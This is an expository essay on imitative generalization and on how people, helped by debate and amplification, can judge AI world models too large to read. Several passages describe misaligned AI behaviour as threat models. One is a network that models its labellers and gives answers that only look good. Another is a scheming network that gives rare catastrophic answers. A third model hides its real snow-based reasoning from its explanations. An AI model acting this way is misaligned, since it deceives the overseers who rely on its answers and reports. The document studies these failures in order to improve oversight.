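# Human judgment of AI world models too large or opaque to read, with help from AI assistants

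## What the human is asked to judge, and why help is needed

Imitative generalization, also called learning the prior, is a proposal for getting trustworthy answers from machine learning on questions whose answers nobody can check. Normally developers train a neural network on questions they can check and trust it to answer the rest sensibly. Under this proposal they would instead search for a world model, meaning a body of background knowledge about how things are and how to reason about them. The world model should be plausible to people and help them answer the checkable questions correctly. People would then use the same world model to answer the questions they cannot check.

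Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed the idea in 2020, and Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him, later wrote a simplified version. It remains a research proposal. Barnes told the AI-risk podcast AXRP (2021) that she could describe hopelessly impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing, but no practical version that seemed likely to work.

The scheme relies heavily on a person to judge how plausible the world model is and what follows from it. That is a reasonable request if the model is a page of text, but a person judging a library or a neural network with billions of weights needs help from other AI systems.

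### Huskies on snow

Barnes's example is a photo-labelling job. Dataset D contains dog photographs labelled with the correct breed, and a second set, D*, contains dog photographs without labels. The labellers know what a dog is but can't tell breeds apart, and no identification guide exists. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some of the huskies in D* stand on grass.

The usual approach is to fit a network to D and run it on D*. But at least two rules fit D: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", and "white pixels in the lower half mean husky". If both get the labels right, D provides no basis for choosing between them, and the network may learn either. A person would reject the white-pixels rule immediately, even one who had never heard of huskies.

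More generally, D stands for the questions with known answers, and D* for the questions people care about but cannot check. In Christiano's version, D might hold several years of forecasts with their outcomes, and D* might hold questions about the coming years whose answers matter for planning.

The person and the network differ here in their priors, the assumptions a learner starts with before any data. Nobody chose the network's prior. It depends on details of training, such as whether the procedure favours small weights, solutions that gradient descent reaches easily, or solutions that still work when units are randomly switched off. Christiano objects that none of these comes close to what a sensible person would believe after studying D.

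### Why the wrong prior might be dangerous

Mislabelling a dog does little harm, but Christiano argues that the network's prior is also a safety problem. His argument starts from the theory of universal priors. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable way of predicting the data. If P is universal and Q is any other computable prior, then P(x) > c·Q(x) for every x, where c is a fixed constant. Any two universal priors therefore end up agreeing, given enough data. But c can be tiny, so the guarantee offers little assurance when the data is finite.

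A universal prior covers many hypotheses, including programs that contain a better prior of their own. Suppose hypotheses had to be written in a programming language where every character is repeated ten times. The best explanation of some data might then begin with a short interpreter for a sensible language, with the rest written in that language. Christiano worries that training does something similar by selecting an agent that reasons about how to predict well, because such an agent has a better prior about the world than the raw network does.

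On AXRP, Barnes gave a more concrete reason to expect this. Training labels contain mistakes and quirks. An honest model of the world is marked wrong on those items, while a system that models the labellers and outputs what they would have written is marked right, so training favours the latter. The two behave almost identically on D, but on D* the system that models the labellers may give answers that merely look good to people. If it predicted well only as a means to another goal, it may do something worse once nobody can check.

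Christiano was unsure how serious this would be in practice, and called it a huge obstruction mainly from a theoretical point of view. A good objection to his remedy is that it still ends with a neural network that imitates people, and that network could pursue its own goals. For instance, it could give catastrophic answers so rarely that none appears in training. He replied that the proposal only secures good answers on average, and that rare failures need separate treatment. But without the proposal, he argued, developers would have no standard for telling good answers on D* from bad ones, so they could not train the network to give good ones. His reply seems right, but it means the proposal is only one component of a safety case and does not reduce the danger of a scheming network.

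### The objective and the steps

Christiano built the proposal up from easier cases. If D and D* are both small, a person can study D and then answer the questions in D* without machine learning. If only D* is large, people can study D and answer a random sample of D*, and a network trained to imitate them can answer the rest. People generalize from D to D*, while the network handles only questions from the same pool as its training examples, where neural networks are most dependable.

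The hard case is a D too large for anyone to absorb, say billions of examples when the person has time for a few pages. Here the proposal introduces z, a candidate world model, and puts two questions to the person. How plausible is z before looking at how well it fits the data? This is the human prior, Prior(z). And if everything in z is true, how probable is answer y to question x? This is the likelihood judgment, P(y|x, z). A search then looks for the z that maximizes

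log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y|x, z),

where the sum runs over every pair (x, y) in D.

The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The probability of z after seeing D is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of D given z. If the answers are independent once z is fixed, the probability of D is a product over items, and taking logs turns the product into a sum. The winner, z*, is therefore the candidate the person would have found most probable if she could have updated on all of D, but she never had to think about more than one item at a time. For the independence condition to hold, z must include anything learned from one photograph that helps in judging another, because the person judging the second will not have seen the first.

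In Barnes's simplified version the work goes like this:

1. People judge the plausibility of various candidates z, and the probability of various answers given z. Since few people can put a number on either, they can compare pairs instead ("which of these two is more likely?"). Developers train models to imitate both judgments, because the search needs far more of them than people could supply.
2. The search adjusts z to raise the total score. People keep judging the current candidates so that the imitating models stay accurate as z changes.
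3. Developers freeze the winner, z*, and people use it to answer a sample of questions from D*.
4. Another model learns to imitate those answers and handles the rest of D*.

The formula picks out a single z, but that z can include uncertainty, such as a range of 2 to 3 for a disease's reproduction number. Barnes stressed that z is not meant as a single best guess about the world. The prior term measures how far z as a whole departs from the person's starting beliefs.

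In imitative generalization, the score of z depends on how well people predict when they use it, so a pleasant but useless z scores badly. It would be simpler to train a model to predict well and explain itself, and to penalize it when the explanation seems suspicious, but then nothing would tie the explanation to the computation behind the prediction.

### The arithmetic

The numbers below are invented, and all logarithms are natural. Suppose D contains some photographs in which the husky is half hidden or looks much like another breed. Labellers who follow the wolf-like-dog rule hesitate over these, but labellers who follow the white-pixels rule don't, because the snow is always visible.

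| Rule in z | Log prior | Log likelihood on D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf-like dog" | −5 | −20 | −25 |
| "White pixels" | −25 | −12 | −37 |

The white-pixels rule fits D better than the wolf-like-dog rule by 8 units, which makes the correct labels about 3,000 times more probable under it. But the person finds it less plausible by 20 units, a factor of nearly 500 million, so the wolf-like-dog rule comes out ahead by 12 units, or roughly 160,000 to one. The person's prior outweighs the evidence in D, and rightly, because the white-pixels rule will mislabel huskies on grass.

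However, the prior counts once, while the likelihood counts once per photograph. If D is three times as large, with the same mix of easy and awkward pictures, the totals become −65 for the wolf-like dog and −61 for the white pixels, so the bad rule wins. The crossover comes at two and a half times the original size. Enough data can therefore outweigh a human prior of fixed strength, and the proposal is meant for cases where D is large.

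A more detailed z would fix the example. Suppose z also describes the shape of the wolf-like dog's ears and the markings on its face, which makes it slightly less plausible but lets it classify most of the difficult photographs correctly. Its log prior is −7 and its log likelihood is −11, for a total of −18. This rule scores higher than the white-pixel rule for any size of D, because it is more plausible and fits better. But the search has to be good enough to find such a z, and z has to be allowed enough length to include the detail.

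### Why a few pages are not enough

In the unassisted version, the person has to take in z before each judgment, so z can't be longer than a few pages. The answers on D* are then "human-level" only in a weak sense, because they come from a person with a few pages of notes, who will do worse than someone who had spent years practising on D.

A network trained directly on D has no such limit. If the careful method gives much worse answers than the careless one, developers will be under pressure to use the careless one. Christiano originally imagined a z far larger than a network. He later came to expect one about the size of the network's weights, because the weights are already a compressed record of D and z only has to compete with them. A z of that size would still be far longer than a few pages.

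Dog breeds are also a favorable example for the method, because much of what there is to know about them can be put into words. Barnes contrasted them with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. She told AXRP that trying to write out everything AlphaFold has learned as text would make the search hopeless and leave the human with no idea what was going on.

A z can be very short if it is just an instruction to copy the output of a certain big neural network. Such a z fits D very well, but using it means trusting a black box on D*, which was the original problem. The human prior has to penalize this z heavily enough that, wherever some structure could be extracted from the network and shown to a person, a z that shows it will score higher. Barnes thought this was "sort of doable" but confusing, and had no method for doing it.

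One objection to relying on human judgment is that people have poor priors. They misjudge even simple claims, which is a large part of why science exists. Defenders reply that science improves matters mostly by collecting data, and still falls back on a preference for simple theories when several fit the data. They add that if people with good assistance came to think the network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it, though this reply depends on how good the assistance is.

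So z has to be something like a library, or take one of several other forms, such as an annotated network, and the person will read almost none of it.

### Decomposition, amplification and debate

Decomposition means splitting a judgment into smaller ones that a person can make directly. For example, a person judging whether a thousand-page dog guide is plausible might check whether each breed's entry describes a possible animal and whether neighbouring entries contradict each other. Each check takes a few minutes, and she then combines the results to judge the whole book.

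Wu, Ouyang and colleagues tried something close to this on entire novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They cut each book into passages and had a version of the language model GPT-3 summarize the passages, then summarize the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Human labellers could write or compare summaries at any level without having read the book, because the input at the higher levels was a set of short summaries. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost over fifty times as much per data point.

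The summaries were generally sensible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of human-written ones, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context. This is a concern for judging a world model in pieces, because that method tends to miss flaws that are visible only across several pieces. Wu and colleagues called it an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed. Books are relatively easy to decompose because they are ordered and divided into chapters.

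Amplification uses decomposition to train AI assistants. A person answers questions with the help of assistants that answer the subquestions. Developers then train new assistants to imitate the person working with this help, and the cycle repeats. For example, to compare two designs for a city's transit system, a person might have copies of the assistant estimate construction costs, likely ridership and the risk of breakdowns, and then weigh the results. The next assistant learns to give that verdict in one step, and the person can use several copies of it to answer a harder question.

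*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a compact notation for this method. Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M, and the method repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). The original account, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), already allowed for material too large for the person to see in full, such as a hundred-page design document. The person looks at small parts as needed and delegates questions about smaller and smaller parts, until a question depends on a single isolated fact. Imitative generalization needs nearly the same arrangement, with z in place of the design document.

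Their experiments were much more modest, using five puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-coded algorithm standing in for the human. The trained system solved them with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on the true answers. It learned from tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say outright that these results give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The method also assumes that a person coordinating several copies of an assistant does at least slightly better than one copy alone, and they support this only with an analogy to human organizations.

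In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who sees only the points they raise. Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if the first has no reply, Bali wins.

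This example comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The hope is that the judge need not hear every consideration about every destination, because strong opponents will go straight to the one that matters. The paper also gives a clearer mathematical example. One debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some huge bound. The opponent disputes the count, so the debater splits the range in two and states a count for each half. The opponent picks the half with the wrong count, the debater splits that half, and they continue until one number is left. The judge can then settle the dispute by checking whether that number is prime, without counting the primes in the whole range.

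In this way, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long they take. The theorem assumes perfect play. With human judges, the method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this claim as an empirical question.

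In the 2018 paper's small test, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to an image classifier that served as judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. No person judged these trials, and the agents could not lie about the pixels they revealed, though debaters who argue in sentences usually can. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises the 2018 paper for mentioning the zero-sum contest only briefly and not analysing it as a game, and sets out to provide that analysis for superintelligent debaters.

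Barnes uses an example to explain why z is needed even if debate and amplification can cope with huge bodies of material, which would let the assistants consult D directly. Two debaters are given a physics problem. One claims that reasoning from conservation of energy will get the right answer more often than adding up the forces. He has no argument for this, only the experience of having tried a great many problems. The other reports the opposite experience. To settle the disagreement, they would have to go back through the examples, and do so again every time a similar claim came up. Imitative generalization goes through the data once and produces z, which the debaters can then cite.

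### The person, the assistants and the search

Three parties now have a hand in the verdict on z, and it is easy to run them together.

Prior(z) and P(y|x, z) are the person's judgments, or a model's imitation of them. If her sense of what is plausible is bad, the scheme has no better standard to use.

The assistants help her apply that standard to a z she cannot read. The person and the assistants together make up the assisted judge. Developers train the assistants to imitate her assisted answers or to win debates before her, and never directly to get the answers in D right. If they were trained to get those answers right, an assistant could learn for itself that huskies go with snow and use this in its advice on what z implies. The score would then credit z with knowledge that z does not contain, and the person would not have judged that knowledge when she judged z.

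The search that produced z selects only for a high total score. If an implausible world model happens to look fine to the assisted judge, the search will return it as readily as a good one. In theory the search and the assistants are separate, but for efficiency developers would probably have the models behind them share many of their weights.

When a person reads a page of text without assistants and finds it believable, the verdict is clearly hers. If the text is the size of a library, she may have seen only forty lines, all chosen by AI systems, and heard from the same systems that the rest is in order. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on human-moderated debate between AI systems, expresses the hope that every answer people rely on will trace back to a setting where a human fully understood why it was correct, while "not deferring much to the model itself". Whether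 this is possible for a whole world model is an open question. When the assisted judge accepts z, the person may have endorsed it on grounds she can assess, or she may only have agreed to trust the assistants.

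## Choosing a form in which the world model can be judged

How much of a world model a person can assess for herself depends on its form. It could be a very long text, a tree of descriptions, text that a model writes on request, a neural network with labels on its parts, or a computer program. The forms that are easiest for people to read tend to make it harder to find a good world model among the vast number of bad ones.

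| Form of z | What a person can read unaided | Where she needs help | Difficulty of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of text | Any page | Finding the pages that matter, noticing conflicts between distant ones | Very hard |
| Tree of descriptions | The top, and a few paths down | Everything off those paths | Hard, because the summaries must be learned too |
| Text written on request | Any passage she asks for | Knowing what to ask for, and whether the passages agree | Perhaps manageable, using a compact code |
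| Labelled network | The labels | Whether the labels match the computation | Easiest to start, because ordinary training supplies a first draft |
| Program | Any short stretch of clear code | Interactions between distant parts | Hard, and tried mainly on small theories |

### A library of text

Christiano first pictured a large z as a library of books containing facts about the world and rules of thumb for reasoning about it. A person can open any book and understand the page she is reading. He also thought that if debate or amplification works at all, text can in some sense express anything, so requiring z to be text shouldn't exclude much.

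The obvious problem is length, since he had in mind texts trillions of words long. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 33,000 years to read one trillion words. Some knowledge, like AlphaFold's, is also hard to put into words. Barnes expected a written account of everything a vision model knows about images to be extremely long too, although diagrams might shorten the part about dogs, because people are good at understanding what they see.

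Searching for a good hypothesis written in text is harder than training a neural network. Developers train a network by adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, called the gradient. Text has no gradient because nothing lies halfway between "wolf" and "fox", so the search has to propose whole edits and test each one. Christiano and Barnes both suggested having people write candidate hypotheses, or variations on the current one, and training a model to imitate them. The search would then consider only the kinds of hypotheses a person might propose, a far smaller space than all possible strings of text.

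### A tree of descriptions

Christiano developed the tree for a different problem. An AI system that runs for years has to store what it observes efficiently, and its human supervisor may not be able to read the stored form. He started with a single picture. An encoder turns it into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. The supervisor can't read the code, but she can say whether the restored picture is a good copy, and her answers are enough to train both the encoder and the decoder. She can supervise operations on the code the same way. For example, if an agent is supposed to change the code so that a winter scene becomes a summer one, she compares the decoded pictures from before and after the change.

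This stops working when one symbol of the efficient code takes many paragraphs of English to explain. Christiano's remedy was to explain the symbol in stages. The simplest units are snippets a person can understand within five seconds. A larger unit has a short heading that refers to a list of further units, each with its own heading and list. With an assistant's help, the supervisor can work with a bundle of up to 1,000 snippets, and so can train an encoder that compresses the bundle into one symbol of a richer language. A stronger assistant then works in that language, and the process repeats. After two rounds, one symbol can stand for a million snippets.

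A dog guide in this form might begin "breeds differ mainly in size, coat and head shape". A few slightly more specific descriptions would come under "coat", and so on down to details like the fur behind a husky's ears.

Suppose each node has ten branches. To reach a trillion (10¹²) leaves, the tree needs twelve levels below the root, or about 1.11 trillion nodes in total. A reader who goes straight from the root to one leaf sees 13 nodes, or one in 85 billion. If she reads all ten options at each level before choosing, she reads 121 nodes, or one in nine billion, which takes about ten minutes at five seconds per node. Wider branching doesn't help her. With 1,000 branches per node, the tree needs only four levels, but she has to read 4,001 nodes to compare every option on the way down, which takes five and a half hours.

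A person can quickly reach any particular claim in the tree but can survey almost none of the whole. This suits a debate, where an opponent can lead her to the leaf he thinks is false. It is much less useful for forming an overall opinion, because she then depends on each description to represent fairly what lies beneath it. The encoder can't keep everything, so it keeps what the supervisor thought important. If no higher description mentions a false leaf, she has no reason to go down that branch. The book summaries in Wu and colleagues' experiment lost important details in much the same way. Christiano saw no philosophical obstacle to the tree, but said it was completely unclear whether the idea was realistic.

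### Text that nobody writes out

A trillion-word text, z, needn't be written out in full. Christiano proposed training a model, Mz, to return the i-th word of z when given the number i. z is then defined as whatever Mz would return if asked for every word, much as a short program can define every digit of pi without storing them.

He doubted that this would work for flat text. It is very difficult for a model to supply the four-hundred-billionth word without having written the ones before it. He preferred to have Mz represent a tree, so that it only unpacks one node into its children at a time.

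A commenter on Christiano's proposal worried about relying on a trained model. If people first consult a passage when they answer questions from D*, nobody has checked Mz's output for that passage, and they must again hope that a network generalizes well. Christiano replied that the plausibility judgment should already have covered every passage. If a passage contributes nothing on D, the model that judges Prior(z) does better by finding it and lowering z's score for needless complexity. But that check happens somewhere in an exponentially large tree of delegated questions, which nobody would carry out in full. The reply works if the trained assistants behave as though someone had carried it out, which is a demanding requirement.

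Mz also complicates the search. The models that judge z would need to take an entire network as input, which is too expensive. Christiano therefore added a compact latent code, a fairly short list of numbers that selects one world model out of many. Call the code c. A single network M(i, c) produces piece i of the world model that c selects, and the search adjusts c:

1. People working with assistants propose many candidate world models. Developers train M to imitate this range of proposals, so that each value of c corresponds to one candidate.
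2. Developers train models of the two human judgments, now written Prior(c) and P(y|x, c). Whenever the assisted judge wants to look something up in z, M supplies the passage for the current c.
3. The search looks for the c with the highest total score, as before.
4. The winning code, c*, is a list of numbers that means nothing to a reader. People read the world model through M(i, c*).

Numbers can change by small amounts, so the search can use gradients again. The plan assumes that a model can learn to imitate people's exploration without too much trouble, and that searching over codes is easier than searching over neural networks. Christiano found both assumptions quite plausible, but he called training M an open problem in machine learning.

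But small changes in a code can produce large changes in meaning. When Bowman and colleagues moved gradually between the codes of two sentences in a language model, the output at one point went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". A similar reversal in a trillion-word z could leave the score unchanged if it concerned a subject that D never tests and went unnoticed in the plausibility judgment. The person would then rely on a false statement when she turned to D*.

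### The distilled core assumption

In the comments on his original post, Christiano changed his mind about the form z should take. A reader had pointed out that the unassisted version depends on what he called the "distilled core assumption", that the important lessons of a huge D fit into a much smaller z. If D records the movements of the planets, for example, z might be the laws of physics. When the assumption holds and the core is small enough to read, the person can apply it to D* herself, without trusting any assistant to behave well on unfamiliar questions. A library-sized z had seemed to make the assumption unnecessary.

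Christiano accepted the assumption, so he came to expect a z about the size of a network's weights, which is small only compared with D. He thought a z that had to match what the network has learned would probably "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". This made him uneasy, because finding a version of the weights that a person can reason with may be the original problem restated. He concluded that z should reflect the structure of the untrusted network, and became less hopeful about training a separate Mz to output everything the network has learned. Geoffrey Irving, first author on the debate paper, came to a similar view in 2022 and called weights a likely endpoint.

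Christiano also postponed the problem of the reader's limited time. He first imagined a person with ample time to study an object the size of the weights, and asked what form would let her understand it. If that worked, he expected the extension to ordinary people with assistants to be straightforward. That order makes sense, but "straightforward" seems optimistic, because an ordinary reader doesn't have time to compare every part of z with every other part and must rely on someone else to choose which parts to compare.

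### A neural network with labels

Barnes described a z of roughly this kind: a neural network with notes on what its parts do. One note might be that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears, and another that the final neuron indicates a husky. The person takes the notes as true, runs the network on a photograph, and sees which parts respond. If the parts for pointed ears, a fluffy coat and a tail are all active, she has reasons to answer "husky" and can assess them.

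The main advantage is that she can leave some parts as black boxes. Barnes gives the example of a blind person labelling the dog photographs. With a text-only z, he would have to work through each image pixel by pixel, doing calculations to find edges before he could recognise a dog. With labelled detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats, he could do the job fairly easily, and the written part of z would be far shorter.

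The search can also start from a network trained on D in the ordinary way. Developers then adjust its weights and labels together to raise the total score. But the starting network comes from the prior that the proposal is meant to replace. If ordinary training has produced a snow detector, someone could label it "husky detector" and the network would fit D just as well. The people supplying the human prior have to reject that label because it doesn't fit the rest of the network, so they need a way to check labels against the computation.

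Barnes saw a resemblance between imitative generalization and microscope AI, a proposal associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In microscope AI, developers train a network, study what it has learned, and let people use that knowledge without ever deploying the network. Imitative generalization would search directly for knowledge in a form people can understand, whereas microscope AI extracts it after training. Both require that such a form exist. OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualizations of the neurons in several vision networks, gives some idea of what it might look like. Barnes reported that the team behind it learned a good deal about how to tell dog breeds apart by playing with it. This is encouraging, but vision is about the easiest case for a human reader, and nobody on the team had to show that they had extracted everything the networks had learned.

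### Programs that people can audit

A world model can be written as a probabilistic program, which draws some of its values at random. People can then examine each part of the model and run the program to see what the parts imply together. A simple epidemic model might draw the reproduction number from a range of 2 to 3, let each infected person infect others at that rate, and reduce contacts by 20% to 50% when schools close. An epidemiologist can dispute any of these assumptions. She can also run the program thousands of times and count how often hospitals fill up. The share of runs in which they do is an estimate of the probability the model gives that outcome, so she doesn't have to guess it from reading the model.

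Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists write them for epidemics and particle physics. The hope is that AI systems would do most of the writing for larger world models. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest having language models write probabilistic programs. They expect these programs to be fairly readable, because language models learn to code from programs that people wrote. They name predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties.

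Their wider proposal, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model with a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that an AI system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least bound the probability that it fails to. This guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, so people audit the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would offer if someone built them successfully. A black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 2, a trained system generates causal models, and people test it by checking whether it assigns enough probability to models that scientists have already proposed. At level 3, human experts must audit the causal models in full, even if machine learning produced them. At level 4, a formal proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of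 the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model and requires safety in every possible world.

AI would help with the audit as well as the writing. Developers could favour theories that translate into ordinary language and back with little error, so that an expert could read the translation. Translating back is a useful test of whether the translation leaves anything out, but it can't show that the theory is true. If one AI system does both translations, it might also settle on phrases from which it can recover more of the theory than the expert can.

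Proofs are easier to check than world models. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of code written by people can check a formal proof, so nobody has to understand the proof. But the checker only confirms that the proof's conclusion follows from the world model. If a program that models an epidemic has the wrong reproduction number, the checker will still accept proofs based on it, though their conclusions may be wrong about the real epidemic.

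Whether experts could audit a whole world model depends on how compact it is. Suppose an expert can check 100 lines of code an hour. A program of ten million lines would then take 50 working years, which a government could pay for if it thought the program important enough. No one could audit a program as long as the trillion-word library. Even the ten-million-line audit would mostly check lines one at a time, so it could miss errors in how they interact.

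Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model adequately by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. To use the bound, somebody also has to know ε, and estimating it requires judging the world model.

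They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems right, but the accurate model might be the AI system's own weights, and the argument gives no reason to expect a readable one. Their remaining reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model lets people see and criticize them. That is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a hidden one, but the explicit model may still be too inaccurate to use.

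People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to a generally intelligent AI. They propose listing the ways a person might behave, without saying how likely each is, and requiring safety under all of them. This can work for a safety guarantee, but it doesn't transfer well to imitative generalization, because there z has to yield a probability for each answer.

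### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model generates theories about what causes what, and a separate network, the inference machine, answers questions by estimating what those theories imply.

They expect the theories to be much smaller than the machinery for using them. The rules of Go, for instance, take about a page of code, while playing Go well takes a large neural network. If the same is true of the world in general, people could audit the theories and leave the calculating to the large network. Go may be a favorable example, however, because people invented its rules and wrote them down, whereas nobody has a page of rules for recognizing a husky.

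Scientist AI combines prior and likelihood as imitative generalization does, but no person supplies the prior. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to state it, so a theory 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable. In the husky example, this prior could favor the worse rule. Counting white pixels takes a line or two of code, whereas "a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" takes far more unless the language already has a word for dogs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question. A world model that covered much more than dog photographs would probably need the concept of a dog anyway, and the better rule would then add little to the model's length.

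Their design also offers some protection when the prior doesn't clearly favor one theory, because it averages over all the plausible theories, whereas imitative generalization in its simple form picks a single z. If both husky rules fit D and have similar priors, Scientist AI's prediction for a husky on grass should be uncertain, which is better than being confidently wrong. But an auditor would have many theories to examine instead of one.

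Bengio and colleagues think the theories will tend to be readable, since a preference for short causal explanations is much like that of scientists. The system would summarize its reasons, and a user or another AI system could ask for more detail about any part. But they concede that the answers will often remain uninterpretable. They compare this to a physicist who knows the laws governing a flowing liquid but guesses where the water will go by an intuition she can't put into words. So a person might approve of every theory and still have to trust a network's estimate of what the theories imply. In imitative generalization, the person or a model trained to imitate her makes that estimate.

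Finding the theories is difficult too. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, which measures height only where the searcher stands. They would begin with all the theories scientists have already proposed, so that the system doesn't overlook those, though it may still miss better ones. As of February 2025, when Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had used these methods to generate causal models only in particular domains, with descriptions short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to produce. Bengio and colleagues knew of no attempt at the scale of those leading models.

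## Getting predictions from a world model the judge has not read

Approving a world model is of little use unless somebody can also work out what it implies. The judge does this by making the likelihood judgment, P(y|x, z). If z is the size of a library, the judge has to answer after seeing only a few hundred words of it, chosen by AI systems.

To do this, she assumes z is true, whether or not she believes it, and asks only what would follow. Any doubts she has about z belong in the human prior. If she let them affect the likelihood as well, she would count them twice.

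### Consulting z by debate or by delegation

In the debate version, two AI systems see the question and can search all of z. Suppose the question is a photograph of a dog. One system argues for "husky" and the other for "malamute", a heavier breed that looks similar. Each quotes short passages of z in support, and the judge then says how probable each answer is. If there are many candidate breeds, she can compare them two at a time. If she finds husky four times as probable as malamute, and malamute twice as probable as Samoyed, the ratio is 8:2:1. The probabilities are then 73%, 18% and 9%, assuming no other breed is possible.

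She may need very little of z for this. For a photograph of a wolf-like dog, she needs the pages on wolf-like dogs and can ignore those on dachshunds. In this respect the likelihood is easier to judge than the plausibility of z as a whole, which depends on every page.

In amplification, the judge questions assistants who don't argue opposing sides. She asks which passages describe wolf-like dogs, whether other passages qualify those descriptions, and what the photograph shows. The assistants can split the search of z among copies of themselves, and the judge combines their answers into a probability. Both procedures are slow, so a model trained to imitate the judge's verdicts would answer most questions.

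### An exception elsewhere in z

Suppose the dog in the photograph is standing on a vet's scale that reads 40 kilograms. The first debater quotes a rule from a volume on northern breeds: a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf is a husky. (This rule and the others in the example are invented.) The judge sees that the dog fits the description and gives husky a probability of 90%.

The second debater then quotes a footnote from a volume on body weight, thousands of pages away. According to the footnote, any wolf-like dog over 35 kilograms is a malamute. The judge reads the scale and lowers husky to 15%. The first debater replies with a third passage, which exempts obese dogs from the weight rule. The judge looks at the photograph again, sees a clear waist, and settles on 10% for husky and 90% for malamute.

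If this photograph is in D with the label "malamute", z scores log 0.9, or about −0.1. If the second debater had missed the footnote, z would have scored log 0.1, or about −2.3, even though it contained the right rule. A good z can lose points because the debaters search it badly. D* has no labels, so nobody could use them to catch the mistake, and the judge would keep answering "husky".

The judge checked some of this herself by reading the scale, looking for a waist and applying three rules written in plain English. Ordinary software can confirm that each quotation appears in z word for word, so neither debater could make up a rule. But she learned of the footnote only because the second debater had found it and stood to win by quoting it. She also took the end of the exchange as a sign that z contains no fourth passage that would change the answer.

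*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on how well people judge debates, explains when a debater's silence is good evidence. A skilled debater can predict which lines of argument would win, and would have used a better reply if it had one, so the judge can infer something from a single debate about all the debates that didn't take place. This inference depends entirely on the debaters' skill. Two debaters who both overlook the fourth passage will also be silent, and some arguments have a flaw that neither side can locate.

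An accurate quotation can also mislead. If z contains the sentence "Beginners assume that a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf is a husky", the software would accept "a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf is a husky" as a genuine quotation. Again, the judge needs the opponent to supply the missing words.

Under amplification, nobody gains by mentioning the footnote. The judge has to ask whether anything in z limits the first rule, and her assistants have to think to look under weight as well as breed. If she forgets to ask, her verdict is wrong, and the next generation of assistants, which learns by imitating her, will also fail to ask. It would help if she made a habit of asking what else in z would change the answer, but an assistant would still have to look in the right volume.

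### Why the score comes from using z

One reader of Barnes's account suggested an approach that might seem to avoid all this work. It trains a single model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding correct predictions and penalizing explanations that sound fishy. People would then only have to read the explanations, not make predictions from them.

Barnes answered that nothing in this scheme forces the explanation to match the reasoning the model actually uses, so people can't use the explanation to predict how the model will generalize. Suppose the model recognizes huskies by the snow, and has also learned that people like explanations that mention fur and wolfish faces. On D it names the right breed and gives a pleasing explanation, so it gets full marks for both. On D* it is shown a husky on grass, labels it a malamute, and gives an equally fluent explanation. The penalty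 has trained the model to leave snow out of its explanations, but the model still relies on snow to identify the breed.

Imitative generalization is meant to remove hidden steps between photograph and answer by having the person predict from z itself. If z doesn't mention snow, she has no reason to consider it. If z says that huskies are the dogs on snow, the human prior can penalize that rule because it is written down. A z that sounds good but doesn't help her predict the answers scores poorly on D. People therefore judge the plausibility of the same text they use to make predictions on D and later on D*.

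This is the best reason for using such a cumbersome procedure, though it depends on the assistants adding no knowledge of their own. Requiring debaters to quote z helps, because the judge can ignore claims without a quotation. But a debater that has noticed the link between huskies and snow could still argue harder for "husky" whenever it sees snow, while quoting a passage about ears.

### Experiments with a hidden story

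The full procedure has been described but not carried out. In the closest experiments, a judge answers questions about a story that she can't read, or can't read properly. Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, many of them science-fiction stories. Researchers generally keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The story stands in for z and the question for x.

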